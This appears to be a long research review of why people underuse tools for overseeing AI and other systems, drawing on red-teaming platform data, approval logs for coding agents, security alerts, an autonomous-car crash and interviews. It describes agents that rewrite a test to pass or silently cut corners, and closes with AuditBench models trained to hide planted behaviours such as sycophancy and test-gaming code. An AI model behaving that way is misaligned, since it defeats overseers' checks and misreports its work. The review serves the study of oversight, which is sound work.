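The results support two explanations. The tools may be good but used superficially, in which case employers should get reviewers to spend more time with them and look at more of what they show. Or the tools themselves may make people too confident, in which case encouraging more use could make reviews worse.

Several findings suggest that people used the tools superficially and could have got more from them. The spike at age 38 was visible on the chart, and one survey respondent with only two months' experience recognised that the model might have picked up a false pattern from it. In FairAware, people who spent longer were more likely to find the worst-off group, and most people ignored the page for investigating causes.

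The 2024 experiment is the best evidence that tools can do harm. Kaur and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, which should have spread hasty or careless people fairly evenly among them, but the groups behaved very differently. People without finished charts read documentation, wrote code and doubted their answers more. Shallow use was therefore partly a response to the tool.

Studies of written explanations also suggest that an explanation can persuade people without informing them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people shown flawed reasoning from a language model often continued to trust the model when they missed the flaw, and that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with its conclusion. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents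 for each correct judgment, so they had a reason to be careful. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer.

A different display can also make people think harder. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants saw which words a model had used to identify fake reviews. When they couldn't make sense of the highlighted words, they ignored them or invented explanations unrelated to how the model worked. When the display also described broader language patterns, participants evaluated the descriptions carefully and compared them with their own reasoning. The study was small, but this change suggests that laziness was not the reason for their first reaction.

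The most plausible account combines the two explanations. A polished chart makes people believe they have understood enough, so they stop before checking what it means. In the 2024 experiment, people who glanced at finished charts did worse than people who had no charts. A reviewer who leaves such a tool closed and investigates by other means may therefore be making the better choice rather than underusing the tool, at least until someone shows that ordinary users benefit from it.

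An experiment could separate the effect of time from the effect of the tool. Researchers could give reviewers transcripts with known faults, with or without a feature dashboard, and require half of each group to spend at least 20 minutes before deciding. If the extra time helped dashboard users find at least as many faults as reviewers without the dashboard, shallow use would be the main problem. If dashboard users still missed more faults after 20 minutes, the dashboard would be misleading them, and its developers would need to change it before anyone asked reviewers to use it more.

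## Usage records and accident investigations

Experiments show what people do with a tool for an hour or two while researchers watch, whereas usage logs and accident investigations cover ordinary use. Logs can record how often thousands of people run a script or approve a request, but not why they do it. Investigators can examine one failure and find out who had which tool, what they were doing at the time and what their employer expected of them. They can't tell how common such behavior is, because nobody investigates an unread warning that did no harm.

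### Red-teaming by hand and by script

Dreadnode, an AI red-teaming company, runs a free website, Crucible, where people try to get past the defences of language models. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Dreadnode researchers Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users could type each attempt into a chat window or write a program that sent attempts automatically. Crucible supplied sample Python code for the program, so anyone who could code a little had a starting point.

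The results count pairs of one user and one challenge that the user tried. A pair counts as solved if the user ever succeeded.

| How the user worked on the challenge | Pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Partly by hand, partly automated | 187 | 63.1% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |

Users who automated at least some of their attempts succeeded 69.5 percent of the time, 22 percentage points more than those who worked only by hand.

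Mulla and colleagues report the rate of automation inconsistently, as 5.2 percent of users in one place, 5.2 percent of attacks in another, and 3 to 5 percent of users elsewhere. The 5.2 percent figure probably describes pairs of a user and a challenge, since their list of challenges adds up to 6,627 pairs, of which 347 involved automation. The automated share of attacks must be much larger, because programs send so many. Manual sessions averaged 8 attempts, which means that programs made more than a quarter of all attempts.

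### Did the programs help, or the people who wrote them?

People who can write such a program probably know more about language models than people who can't, and may also be more patient, so they might have solved more challenges by hand too. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41 percent never solved a challenge. Most people who tried only briefly will have worked by hand, which would lower the manual success rate even if automation didn't help.

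The way Mulla and colleagues classified sessions adds to this problem. They had to infer from the pattern of attempts whether a program was at work. They grouped attempts with no gap of more than five minutes into one session. They labelled sessions with over 1,000 attempts, or over 40 in any minute, as automated, and sessions with 10 or fewer attempts as manual. They labelled another 159 sessions by hand and trained a classifier on these examples. Two language models then checked the sessions the classifier flagged as automated, and a session counted as automated if either model classified it that way.

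These rules classify somebody who gives up after six tries as a manual user and somebody who types 1,001 attempts over a long day as an automated one. The two models also disagreed considerably, flagging 580 and 881 sessions. The final count was 868 out of 19,823, oddly lower than the second model's total. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably counted some manual sessions as automated.

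Differences between the challenges don't explain the gap, since automated attempts succeeded more often in 25 of the 30. To separate skill from method, Dreadnode could check how the people who automated did on the challenges they tackled by hand. If they also solved about 70 percent of those, the programs would explain little of the gap. A better test would give a working program to half of a group of equally skilled users and compare the two halves' results.

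Even if automation helps, working by hand was often the sensible choice. The median successful solution took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, and there is little reason to write a program for a problem that can be solved by hand in two minutes. People do seem to switch when working by hand plainly fails. On the two challenges for which Mulla and colleagues list no successes by hand, 48 and 85 percent of users automated.

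Of the 83 people who tried a challenge called "turtle" by hand, 7 solved it, compared with 3 of the 4 who automated it. If those four were typical, many of the others gave up or kept typing when a better method was available. But four people are too few to establish that, and on "brig1", the hardest challenge, automation raised the success rate only from 4 to 6 percent.

Crucible users were volunteers and competitors, and unlike reviewers who miss a defect that shows no symptoms, they always knew when they had failed. Reviewers may therefore be even slower to try another method. However, a coding agent can now write the program in minutes, so automation takes much less work than it did when these records ended in March 2025.

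### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Newer records cover approval prompts, which let a person allow or refuse an action proposed by an AI agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent.

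Both documents promote "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether to approve requests instead of the user, so Anthropic had a reason to present manual approval unfavourably. A high approval rate also doesn't by itself show carelessness. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a user who rejects only the dangerous ones will still approve 99 percent.

Anthropic contrasts the 97 percent with users' responses to the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, so they are willing to say no. But people turn down a plan for many reasons, such as preferring another design, and they can judge it against what they wanted. A single shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) is harder to judge and usually harmless. The contrast shows that users respond differently to the two kinds of request, but not that they overlook dangerous commands.

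Many users also arrange not to see the requests. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission request. Some of these rules allow any command, and many others allow any code in a given programming language, which in practice is nearly as broad. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

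The 97 percent therefore covers only the requests that users still saw, and the people most tired of these requests had partly dropped out of the count. An employer who looked only at the approval rate would miss this larger change, because the rate doesn't count requests that never appear.

Skipping the checks on an isolated test machine may risk very little, but it looks the same in the logs as skipping them on a company's live database.

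### A dangerous command among the routine ones

To find out whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

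Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is the best evidence so far for approval fatigue among people supervising an AI agent. Even early in a session, the testers refused a smaller share than the exhausted reviewer in Turan's simulation, who stops 20 percent of dangerous actions.

Fatigue can therefore explain only a small part of the failure. More than four-fifths of the testers who saw the command early, before they had much time to tire, let it through. Limiting requests to 20 a session might keep the share who catch it near 17 percent, which would still be very poor oversight. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline either. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the later results could include more hasty testers unless the researchers chose the moment of the swap at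 random.

The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code in it, and knew that somebody was evaluating them. They could reasonably have assumed that nothing terrible would happen. They might have read more carefully before letting an agent delete files from a real project. The 13.6 percent figure is good evidence that people can click past an obvious danger, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so at work.

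Anthropic's records of real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users chose the mode and may have done so to suit the job. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a language model graded the harm.

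The classifier is also less reliable than the 89 percent suggests. In an earlier test, it let through 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic warned that a user who reviews every action carefully might be worse off with auto mode. The testers' results make it uncertain how many users review actions that carefully.

### What changes with experience

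If production bias explains the underuse, people should settle early on a few familiar ways of checking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) partly tests this prediction by comparing Claude Code users with different amounts of experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent's actions are all approved automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
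| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or stops because the user interrupted it.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, a fall in manual approvals is not a reliable sign of weaker oversight, and a company that requires staff to approve every action could be making experienced users work the way beginners do.

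The interruptions don't prove that experienced users are watching for faults, though. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. About 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In another 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Many interruptions come from impatience or a change of plan, so a rise from 5 to 9 percent could reflect more corrections, more impatience or both.

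Users also have to notice a problem before they interrupt an agent. A user watching the payment agent would have had little reason to stop it at step 41. Approving each action separately would at least have shown them the edited test, although the testers' results suggest that many people would have approved it.

Users changed their method as they gained experience, which counts against the simplest version of the skill plateau idea, in which people keep their first method indefinitely. But the comparison doesn't refute the idea, because the new method takes less work at every step, so Fu and Gray's account of small rewards would also predict the change. Anthropic saw signs that the interruption rate levels off among the most experienced users, but had too little data on them to be sure. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually keen, and may have worked differently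 from the start.

Skilled users seem to get better results while checking less often. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which Claude rated how well each user understood the task. An instruction typically set off about 5 actions by the agent when it came from a novice and 12 when it came from an expert. Among users with at least intermediate expertise, 28 to 33 percent of sessions ended in "verified success", compared with 15 percent for novices. Experts can give more precise instructions, so checking in less often may do no harm.

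But a session could count as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had reached their goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved work. The payment repair would probably have met both conditions, so the verified successes may include sessions that left undetected defects.

People also appear to check individual actions less on complex tasks. Among businesses and developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. A task with hundreds of steps is hard to approve step by step. Anthropic can't see what its customers do afterwards, so they may have reviewed the finished work.

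### Alerts in a security operations centre

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks, have used monitoring consoles for much longer than AI companies have. Like reviewers of flagged transcripts, their analysts have the basic task of deciding which of the software's alerts matter.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the nine-member team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They compared 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 with the team's own reports on successful attacks. They could sort the alerts from December 2020 onward by cause.

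| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Harmless activity that correctly matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The false-alarm rate depends on what counts as false. Nearly half of the Illinois alerts were "benign triggers", in which the software correctly detected something that the organisation had good reason to tolerate, such as weak encryption on a machine about to be retired. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 20 members of such teams for *99% False Positives* (2022) and were told that most so-called false positives were benign triggers. Another quarter of the Illinois alerts came from real attacks that failed. An analyst looking only for successful attacks would find about one relevant alert in 13,000.

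Even that ratio greatly overstates how often analysts had a separate chance to catch an attacker, because a single break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts for successful attacks.

An automatic blocking system handled 45 percent of the alerts, leaving about 13,764 a day. If all nine people worked eight hours every day and did nothing else, they would have 19 seconds per alert. Nobody could investigate alerts properly at that speed, so most had to go unopened. This would be underuse only if analysts skipped the alerts most likely to matter, and the alert data don't show which ones they opened.

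Even an analyst who read every alert would have missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period, because they could not be detected from the network alerts. To reduce the load, the monitoring software also combined repeated scans by one attacker into a single alert and left out the list of machines scanned. An analyst would have had to search a separate, much larger log to find out which machines were at risk.

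Analysts may still judge individual alerts well. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 employees of a working security centre on real alarms from their own network. They correctly decided whether an alarm was a true security problem in 83 percent of cases, but could rarely justify the decision correctly. They may have recognised patterns they couldn't put into words. They may also have assumed that each alarm was what similar alarms usually turn out to be, which works well until an unusual attack looks like a routine alarm.

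### Three and a half hours of alerts

The 2021 break-in shows that a console can display strong evidence for hours before anyone acts on it. The attacker got into a server at 3:42 a.m., and the first alert followed two minutes later. By 7:11 there had been about 1,100 alerts on that server, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine in any four-hour window. An analyst then recognised the attack and immediately cut off the server.

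Yang and colleagues establish only when the team responded, which doesn't show that the alerts went unread. The person on duty may have been dealing with something else, or may have seen the alerts and not understood them. The team works around the clock with fewer people at night. Among attacks with exact times, more began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. That pattern points to staffing more than to the habits of individual analysts.

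Yang and colleagues also mention the breach at the retailer Target, where the security team failed to heed alerts that could have helped it stop the attack. Failing to heed an alert can mean that nobody opened it, that somebody opened it and misjudged it, or that one team didn't pass the warning to another. A better dashboard might help with the second problem but not the third.

### The camera in the test car

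The clearest case of a neglected tool comes from a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the trip from the car's data and cameras.

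One of those cameras faced the operator. Its video showed that while the car was moving, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the operator had put a phone. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes, the operator looked down 23 times, and looked back up at the road only about a second before the impact.

The automated system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified them as a person, and it sounded a warning only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had relied on the operator to handle emergencies. According to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*, investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

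The operator supervised the car, and Uber's managers supervised the operator. The managers could review operators' behaviour after each trip, but investigators found that they "rarely did so". Footage from the inward-facing camera could have shown them that the human check on the AI system was failing, although the camera was not quite an oversight tool in the usual sense because it recorded the operator rather than the system.

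Someone who looks down a third of the time will do so in almost any five-minute clip. The video that investigators analysed came from the trip that ended in the crash, so it can't show how the operator behaved on earlier trips. If those trips were similar, though, a manager might have discovered the problem by watching five minutes of video from one of them.

According to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber treated handling a phone while operating a test car as grounds for dismissal, and posters near the drivers' lounge repeated the ban. But the operator had no disciplinary record and had received a company performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The award was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, all of which managers could grade without watching any video.

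The same report suggests why the video went unwatched. Uber's self-driving division had a team for the technical safety of its system, but no separate division or manager for operational safety and no formal safety plan. Reviewing the footage may have been nobody's job. Uber had also removed the second person who used to ride in each car, so nobody sat beside the operator to notice the phone.

In its testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's "ineffective oversight of the vehicle operator" as a contributing factor. The managers' part in this can be explained without production bias or fatigue. People can fail to use a tool because their employer never made using it part of anyone's job, and training them to use it better would then have little effect.

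### The crashes that didn't happen

The investigation can't show how dangerous it generally is to leave such footage unwatched. Suppose 90 out of 100 companies testing self-driving cars never watch their video, and watching it would make no difference to safety. If 10 companies have a fatal crash, investigators will still find unwatched video at about 9 of them. The evidence also looks easier to find in hindsight than it was, because investigators know which trip to examine.

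The Uber case is stronger evidence than such a coincidence, since the video showed the behaviour that caused the crash. But to estimate how much regular viewing reduces the risk, researchers would need viewing records from companies with and without accidents. They would also need to know how managers chose which trips to watch, because if a company reviews video only after complaints, its drivers could appear more dangerous the more video it watches.

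## What reviewers say about how they work

Reviewers can give some of the reasons that usage logs leave out. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. The hour-long video interviews took place in July and August 2025. All the developers used agents at work at least once a week, 12 used them daily, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more.

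Twelve interviewees worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, though on separate teams. The researchers had wanted a wider mix, but non-disclosure agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to talk. The interviews therefore mostly describe keen users at a rich company who check agents while writing software, not as their main job.

### Before, during and after the agent's work

Dhanorkar and colleagues sorted what the developers did into four forms of oversight.

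| Form of oversight | When it happens | What one developer did |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before giving the agent a task | Kept a list of things the agent must never delete |
| Co-planning | Before the agent starts work | Wrote the crucial piece of code when the agent's plan missed the point |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Stopped an agent that had gone off track and restarted it with a new prompt |
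| Post hoc review | After the agent finishes | Read and approved every line |

The researchers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, and those questions partly shaped the categories. But the developers put real effort into the early stages, often to have less to check later. One had decided that watching every step was "not scalable", and now worked through a series of written specifications with the agent before it wrote any code. A company that measured only how long its developers spent reading finished code would miss this work.

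### Unread reasoning and default settings

Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never looked for its reasoning, the running commentary in which it explains what it is doing, and those who opened it only skimmed it. Developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

Reviewers had some good reasons for not watching agents as they worked. On production software they mostly delegated small tasks that took the agent a minute or less, and they could inspect the result right after. One developer said the agent was wrong about its own reasons perhaps 10 percent of the time, and sounded just as confident when it was wrong. Another found that correcting an agent in the middle of a run didn't get it back on track, so noticing a mistake early saved little work. Watching is more useful when a run is long or the agent could do something irreversible, such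 as erasing a database.

Leaving the settings alone is harder to defend, because an hour spent on them could improve every later task. One developer had seen videos about customising the agent but had "not messed around with the configurations too much" and got on with the job instead, as production bias would lead us to expect. Another called the file of standing instructions "the most important asset" and revised it constantly. Others had less choice. One used an agent that a different team had set up, and several believed they had little control over how an agent worked. Nobody measured whether customised agents made fewer mistakes, so the defaults may have been good enough for some of this work.

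### Four shortcuts

Most of what the developers described was review of finished work, and here Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts.

Some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One read the plan, objected to anything that looked wrong, and ignored the steps that followed, saying "I don't care what it does in between." In the payment case, the plan could have been to find the fault, repair it and run the tests. A reviewer who approved that plan would have had no warning that the agent would rewrite a test at step 41.

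Developers also treat passing tests as a proxy for correct code. One always asked the agent for test results because they were easier to review than the code. Another imagined never reading the code again, but only if people took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured exactly what the product manager or designer wanted. This position is more careful than the researchers' label for the shortcut, that passing tests "guarantee" correctness. The payment agent would have broken the second developer's condition about tests by changing one.

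Reviewers usually coped with too much information by eyeballing it. One developer skimmed the line that introduces each function, asked whether the function was needed, and checked that the agent's changes matched its stated reasons. For large changes, another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the program. The diagram can reveal a missing component, but it may repeat mistakes in the code because the same agent produced both.

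The developers also tended to trust an agent on unfamiliar work, where they were least able to judge it. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said, adding that they had reviewed every line. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when the answers agreed. If each agent is wrong in one case out of five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only one case out of 25. If they tend to make the same mistakes, both could be wrong in nearly one case out of five, and comparing their answers would catch few errors.

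Combining shortcuts has the same weakness. If a reviewer had read the payment agent's plan, seen that the tests passed and skimmed its summary, all three checks would have supported approval, but each relies on something the agent wrote or could change.

### Were the shortcuts necessary?

Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness. They argue that agents produce more than anyone can examine completely, so developers settle for checks that are good enough. The researchers disagreed at first, because one saw risky shortcuts and another saw ways of coping. They settled the question by going back to the interviews to look at the developers' motives. Those motives can show that the developers weren't lazy, but not that the shortcuts were safe, and nobody examined the developers' code for faults they had missed.

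Because the tasks are small, it is reasonable not to monitor them live. But people can often read a small change in full afterwards, which weakens the case that they need shortcuts. The developer who approved every line read the changes in full, and considered this essential for software that other teams depend on.

But someone who delegates 40 small tasks a day and spends five minutes reading each result needs three hours and 20 minutes for review. Several developers complained that agents produced a lot of code, which was slow to read because the developers hadn't written it themselves. They also had to review the code again each time the agent fixed something, in case it had changed anything else. Whether reviewers need to take shortcuts therefore depends partly on how much work their employer expects.

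The developers adjusted their checking to the stakes, giving agents more freedom on prototypes and reading more closely when adding to an established product. This looks more like weighing trade-offs than pure habit.

The argument that small tasks make monitoring optional doesn't cover the developer who didn't care what happened in between. This developer was one of the few who let agents run for 15 to 20 minutes, when there is more to miss. One person can't establish a pattern, and Dhanorkar and colleagues call for research on longer and more complex tasks.

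### One fly in place of the group

People whose job is to find an agent's mistakes may check its work differently from the developers. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Passi had also worked on the developer interviews. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks acceptably. Their work was closer to AI safety review than the developers' was, although they were judging scientific method, not safety.

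In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Its answer fell within the accepted range, so the team at first counted the run as a success. When they reviewed how the agent had reached the answer, they found that it had used only one fly, which happened to be typical of the group.

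The answer alone could not show whether the agent had used the right method. In an invented example, five flies speed up by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres per second. Averaging all five gives 3, and so does wrongly using only the third fly. A reviewer would need to check the agent's code, or its answer for a new set of flies in which the chosen one was unusual.

Reading the record of what an agent did can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them and would still have to work out which messages mattered.

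For monitoring, Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few important cues instead of everything. The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, used a plot of a fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate as the fly walks, so if they don't, something has gone wrong early in the analysis. But Ryo also described an error that this plot would probably not expose. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks the difference can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the curves still look sensible. A reviewer therefore has to know which faults a quick visual check can reveal. The team examined runs after they had finished, so the example doesn't show how well anyone would use such a plot while an agent was working.

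The team also debated how much to tell an agent in advance, which Passi and Singh call steering. Short prompts left the agent to choose a method and exposed its bad assumptions. Long prompts could supply so much of the method that success was no longer good evidence of the agent's ability. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. Someone who only wants the work done would probably choose the long prompt, unless writing it takes longer than doing the task.

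Passi and Singh conclude that a person in the loop needs more than a pause button. The person must know what the system can do, see what it is doing and be able to control it, and the companies that build and deploy agents have to make that possible. The fly case supports part of this, since the team found the fault only because it had the records, the expertise and the time. But the fieldwork can't show how often people with all three would still accept the answer without checking further.

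### Red-teamers who wanted automation but didn't use it

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, most of them at technology companies or universities. Of the 15 in the main study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. They described these tools as inaccurate, poorly performing or unsuited to their needs. One said that harmful content often takes human thought to recognise.

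These complaints suggest another reason why few people automated their attacks on Dreadnode's website. Some red-teamers may have considered the tools and rejected them. However, more than half of the red-teamers in China had less than a year's experience, and Ren and colleagues did not test the tools, so it is unclear how many of the complaints came from people who had used them thoroughly.

One red-teamer did find a use for automation. He needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a system, but good examples were scarce, so he had ChatGPT write many versions of each one. His whole team adopted the method, which automated a tedious part of a job he already understood and left the judgment to people.

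Penetration testers, who break into computer systems to find their weaknesses, appear much keener to use such tools. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), 95.2 percent of 167 survey respondents had used tools based on language models for this work in the past year. Their tool use centred on general coding agents, which are more flexible than specialised red-teaming software. The tools may also have improved since the interviews in China, or the survey may have attracted people who already liked them. A penetration tester can also usually see whether an attack worked, whereas a red-teamer may have to decide whether a subtle answer is harmful.

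Some red-teamers had little reason to want a tool that finds more faults. On the fifth day of one test, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. On another project, leaders ordered a team to stop its attacks after it broke into a weather system in a way the defenders couldn't fix. Testing usually came after developers had built the product, when repairs are expensive. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes red-teaming in industry as competing for time and attention within release cycles.

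The work can also be distressing. Red-teamers told Ren and colleagues that they labelled violent or pornographic material for hours, with little or no psychological support from their employers. One woman said that managers had gradually moved the pornography work to women after men complained or left. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) lists insecure employment as another hazard, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that non-disclosure agreements have kept workers from speaking about their conditions. A reviewer might avoid opening another disturbing transcript to protect their health, which would look like neglect in a usage log. Nobody knows how common this is, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes psychological research on red-teamers as limited.

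### Audit tools and fairness toolkits

People who audit AI systems also complain that tools don't fit their work. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners in North America and Europe and catalogued 390 tools. They found well over a hundred tools for measuring performance but only two for communicating an audit's results. They found none for cleaning and organising data, although one government auditor said 90 percent of the work was figuring out what the data meant.

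Auditors often built their own tools instead, including programs that collect data from websites and break whenever a site changes. Some also doubted the methods behind popular software. One, at a start-up, was "still not convinced of the validity" of some of them. Avoiding such a tool isn't underuse if the doubts are justified. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners in which 62 percent used existing tools, so auditors don't reject tools in general.

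Fairness toolkits, which measure whether a model treats groups of people differently and can help correct it, are the best-studied case. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners think aloud as they tried two toolkits for the first time, and also surveyed 56 people. Practitioners wanted toolkits they could learn quickly and fit into their existing software. Some misused the toolkits, which the researchers attribute largely to how little time organisations allow for fairness work. The busiest people may be missing from these results, since only 11 of the 41 practitioners who responded to the invitation finished the study.

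Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 software practitioners and got a different result. People intended to use a toolkit mainly if they expected it to be useful, and habit was the best predictor of how often they said they used one. How easy they thought the toolkit was to use and how much support their organisation gave made no detectable difference.

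This doesn't refute the complaints about time. The survey asked about ease of use, and a person can find a toolkit easy and still have no time for it. The estimate for ease was also imprecise. A one-standard-deviation difference in perceived ease went with a 0.06-standard-deviation difference in intention, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.23. Voria and colleagues preferred respondents who already knew fairness toolkits, so people who had given up at the start were probably underrepresented. The result for habit is less informative than it sounds, because anyone who uses a tool often is likely to agree that using it has become a habit.

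The reasons people give for leaving tools alone have unequal support.

| Reason | Who describes it | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the work | Red-teamers (Ren and colleagues), auditors (Ojewale and colleagues), fairness practitioners (Deng and colleagues) | Recurs across jobs, but mostly self-reported |
| No time | Fairness practitioners (Deng and colleagues) | Researchers watched only 11 people, on a set task and not in their own jobs |
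| No reward for finding faults | Red-teamers (Ren and colleagues) | Detailed accounts from a few workplaces |
| False alarms | Content moderators, as described by Zhang and colleagues | A commentary, with no count of false alarms |

The last row comes from *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025), which warns that filters that wrongly flag acceptable posts could overload moderators with extra work. It also reports that some moderators struggled to fit automated tools into their routines. The security analysts who described most of their false positives as benign triggers provide better evidence that useless alerts are common.

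These reasons need different remedies. Better tool design could fix poor fit and false alarms, but it would do little for a red-teamer whose manager wants the defenders to win.

### What people can't report about themselves

Interviews can reveal things that logs don't contain, such as a manager's hint or a developer's belief that the settings make no difference. They are much weaker evidence of how often or how well people check. Dhanorkar and colleagues, for example, did not measure how often anyone used the four shortcuts.

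A developer gains little by telling researchers from the same company that they ignore an agent's reasoning, so the admission is probably true. A claim to have read every line is more flattering and deserves less trust. Even if the developer who shipped the Go feature did read every line carefully, they may have been unable to recognise a mistake.

Reviewers may honestly not realize how shallowly they use their tools. A defect that causes no visible problem gives them no reason to recheck their work. In the coding experiment, participants were confident about most of the faulty solutions they submitted. Running tests and reading a summary also feel like checking, even when neither could have exposed the fault. Reviewers who look back on the checks they made will seldom notice that they left out one they never thought of.

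The explanations people give may be incomplete too. It is easier to tell an interviewer that a tool is inaccurate than to admit never having learned to use it, and someone who gave up after ten minutes may sincerely believe the tool was at fault. Ruling out these possibilities when reviewers complain about poor tools would require testing the tools.

Researchers can make reviewers' accounts of their work more reliable by asking about particular pieces of it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners about datasets and articles they had published, to reduce "idealized recall". A company could similarly choose a case from last week, ask the reviewer what they opened and why, and compare the answer with the log. If the reviewer remembers checking an edit but the log shows that nobody opened it, the memory is wrong. If the log shows they did open it, the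 interviewer can ask what they would have expected to see if the agent had cheated.

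## AI auditors given the same kinds of tools

Human reviewers may neglect a tool because they are bored or poorly rewarded. An AI auditor isn't paid, so if it also neglects useful tools, boredom and pay can't fully explain underuse, although they may still matter for people. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools, but its results are also relevant to this question.

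### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to each show one of 14 unusual behaviours. Some copies give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. Others respond to impossible programming problems with code that only satisfies the test cases, and present it as a complete solution. The researchers then trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked directly. They used two methods to plant the behaviours and two to prevent confessions, which gave four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in total.

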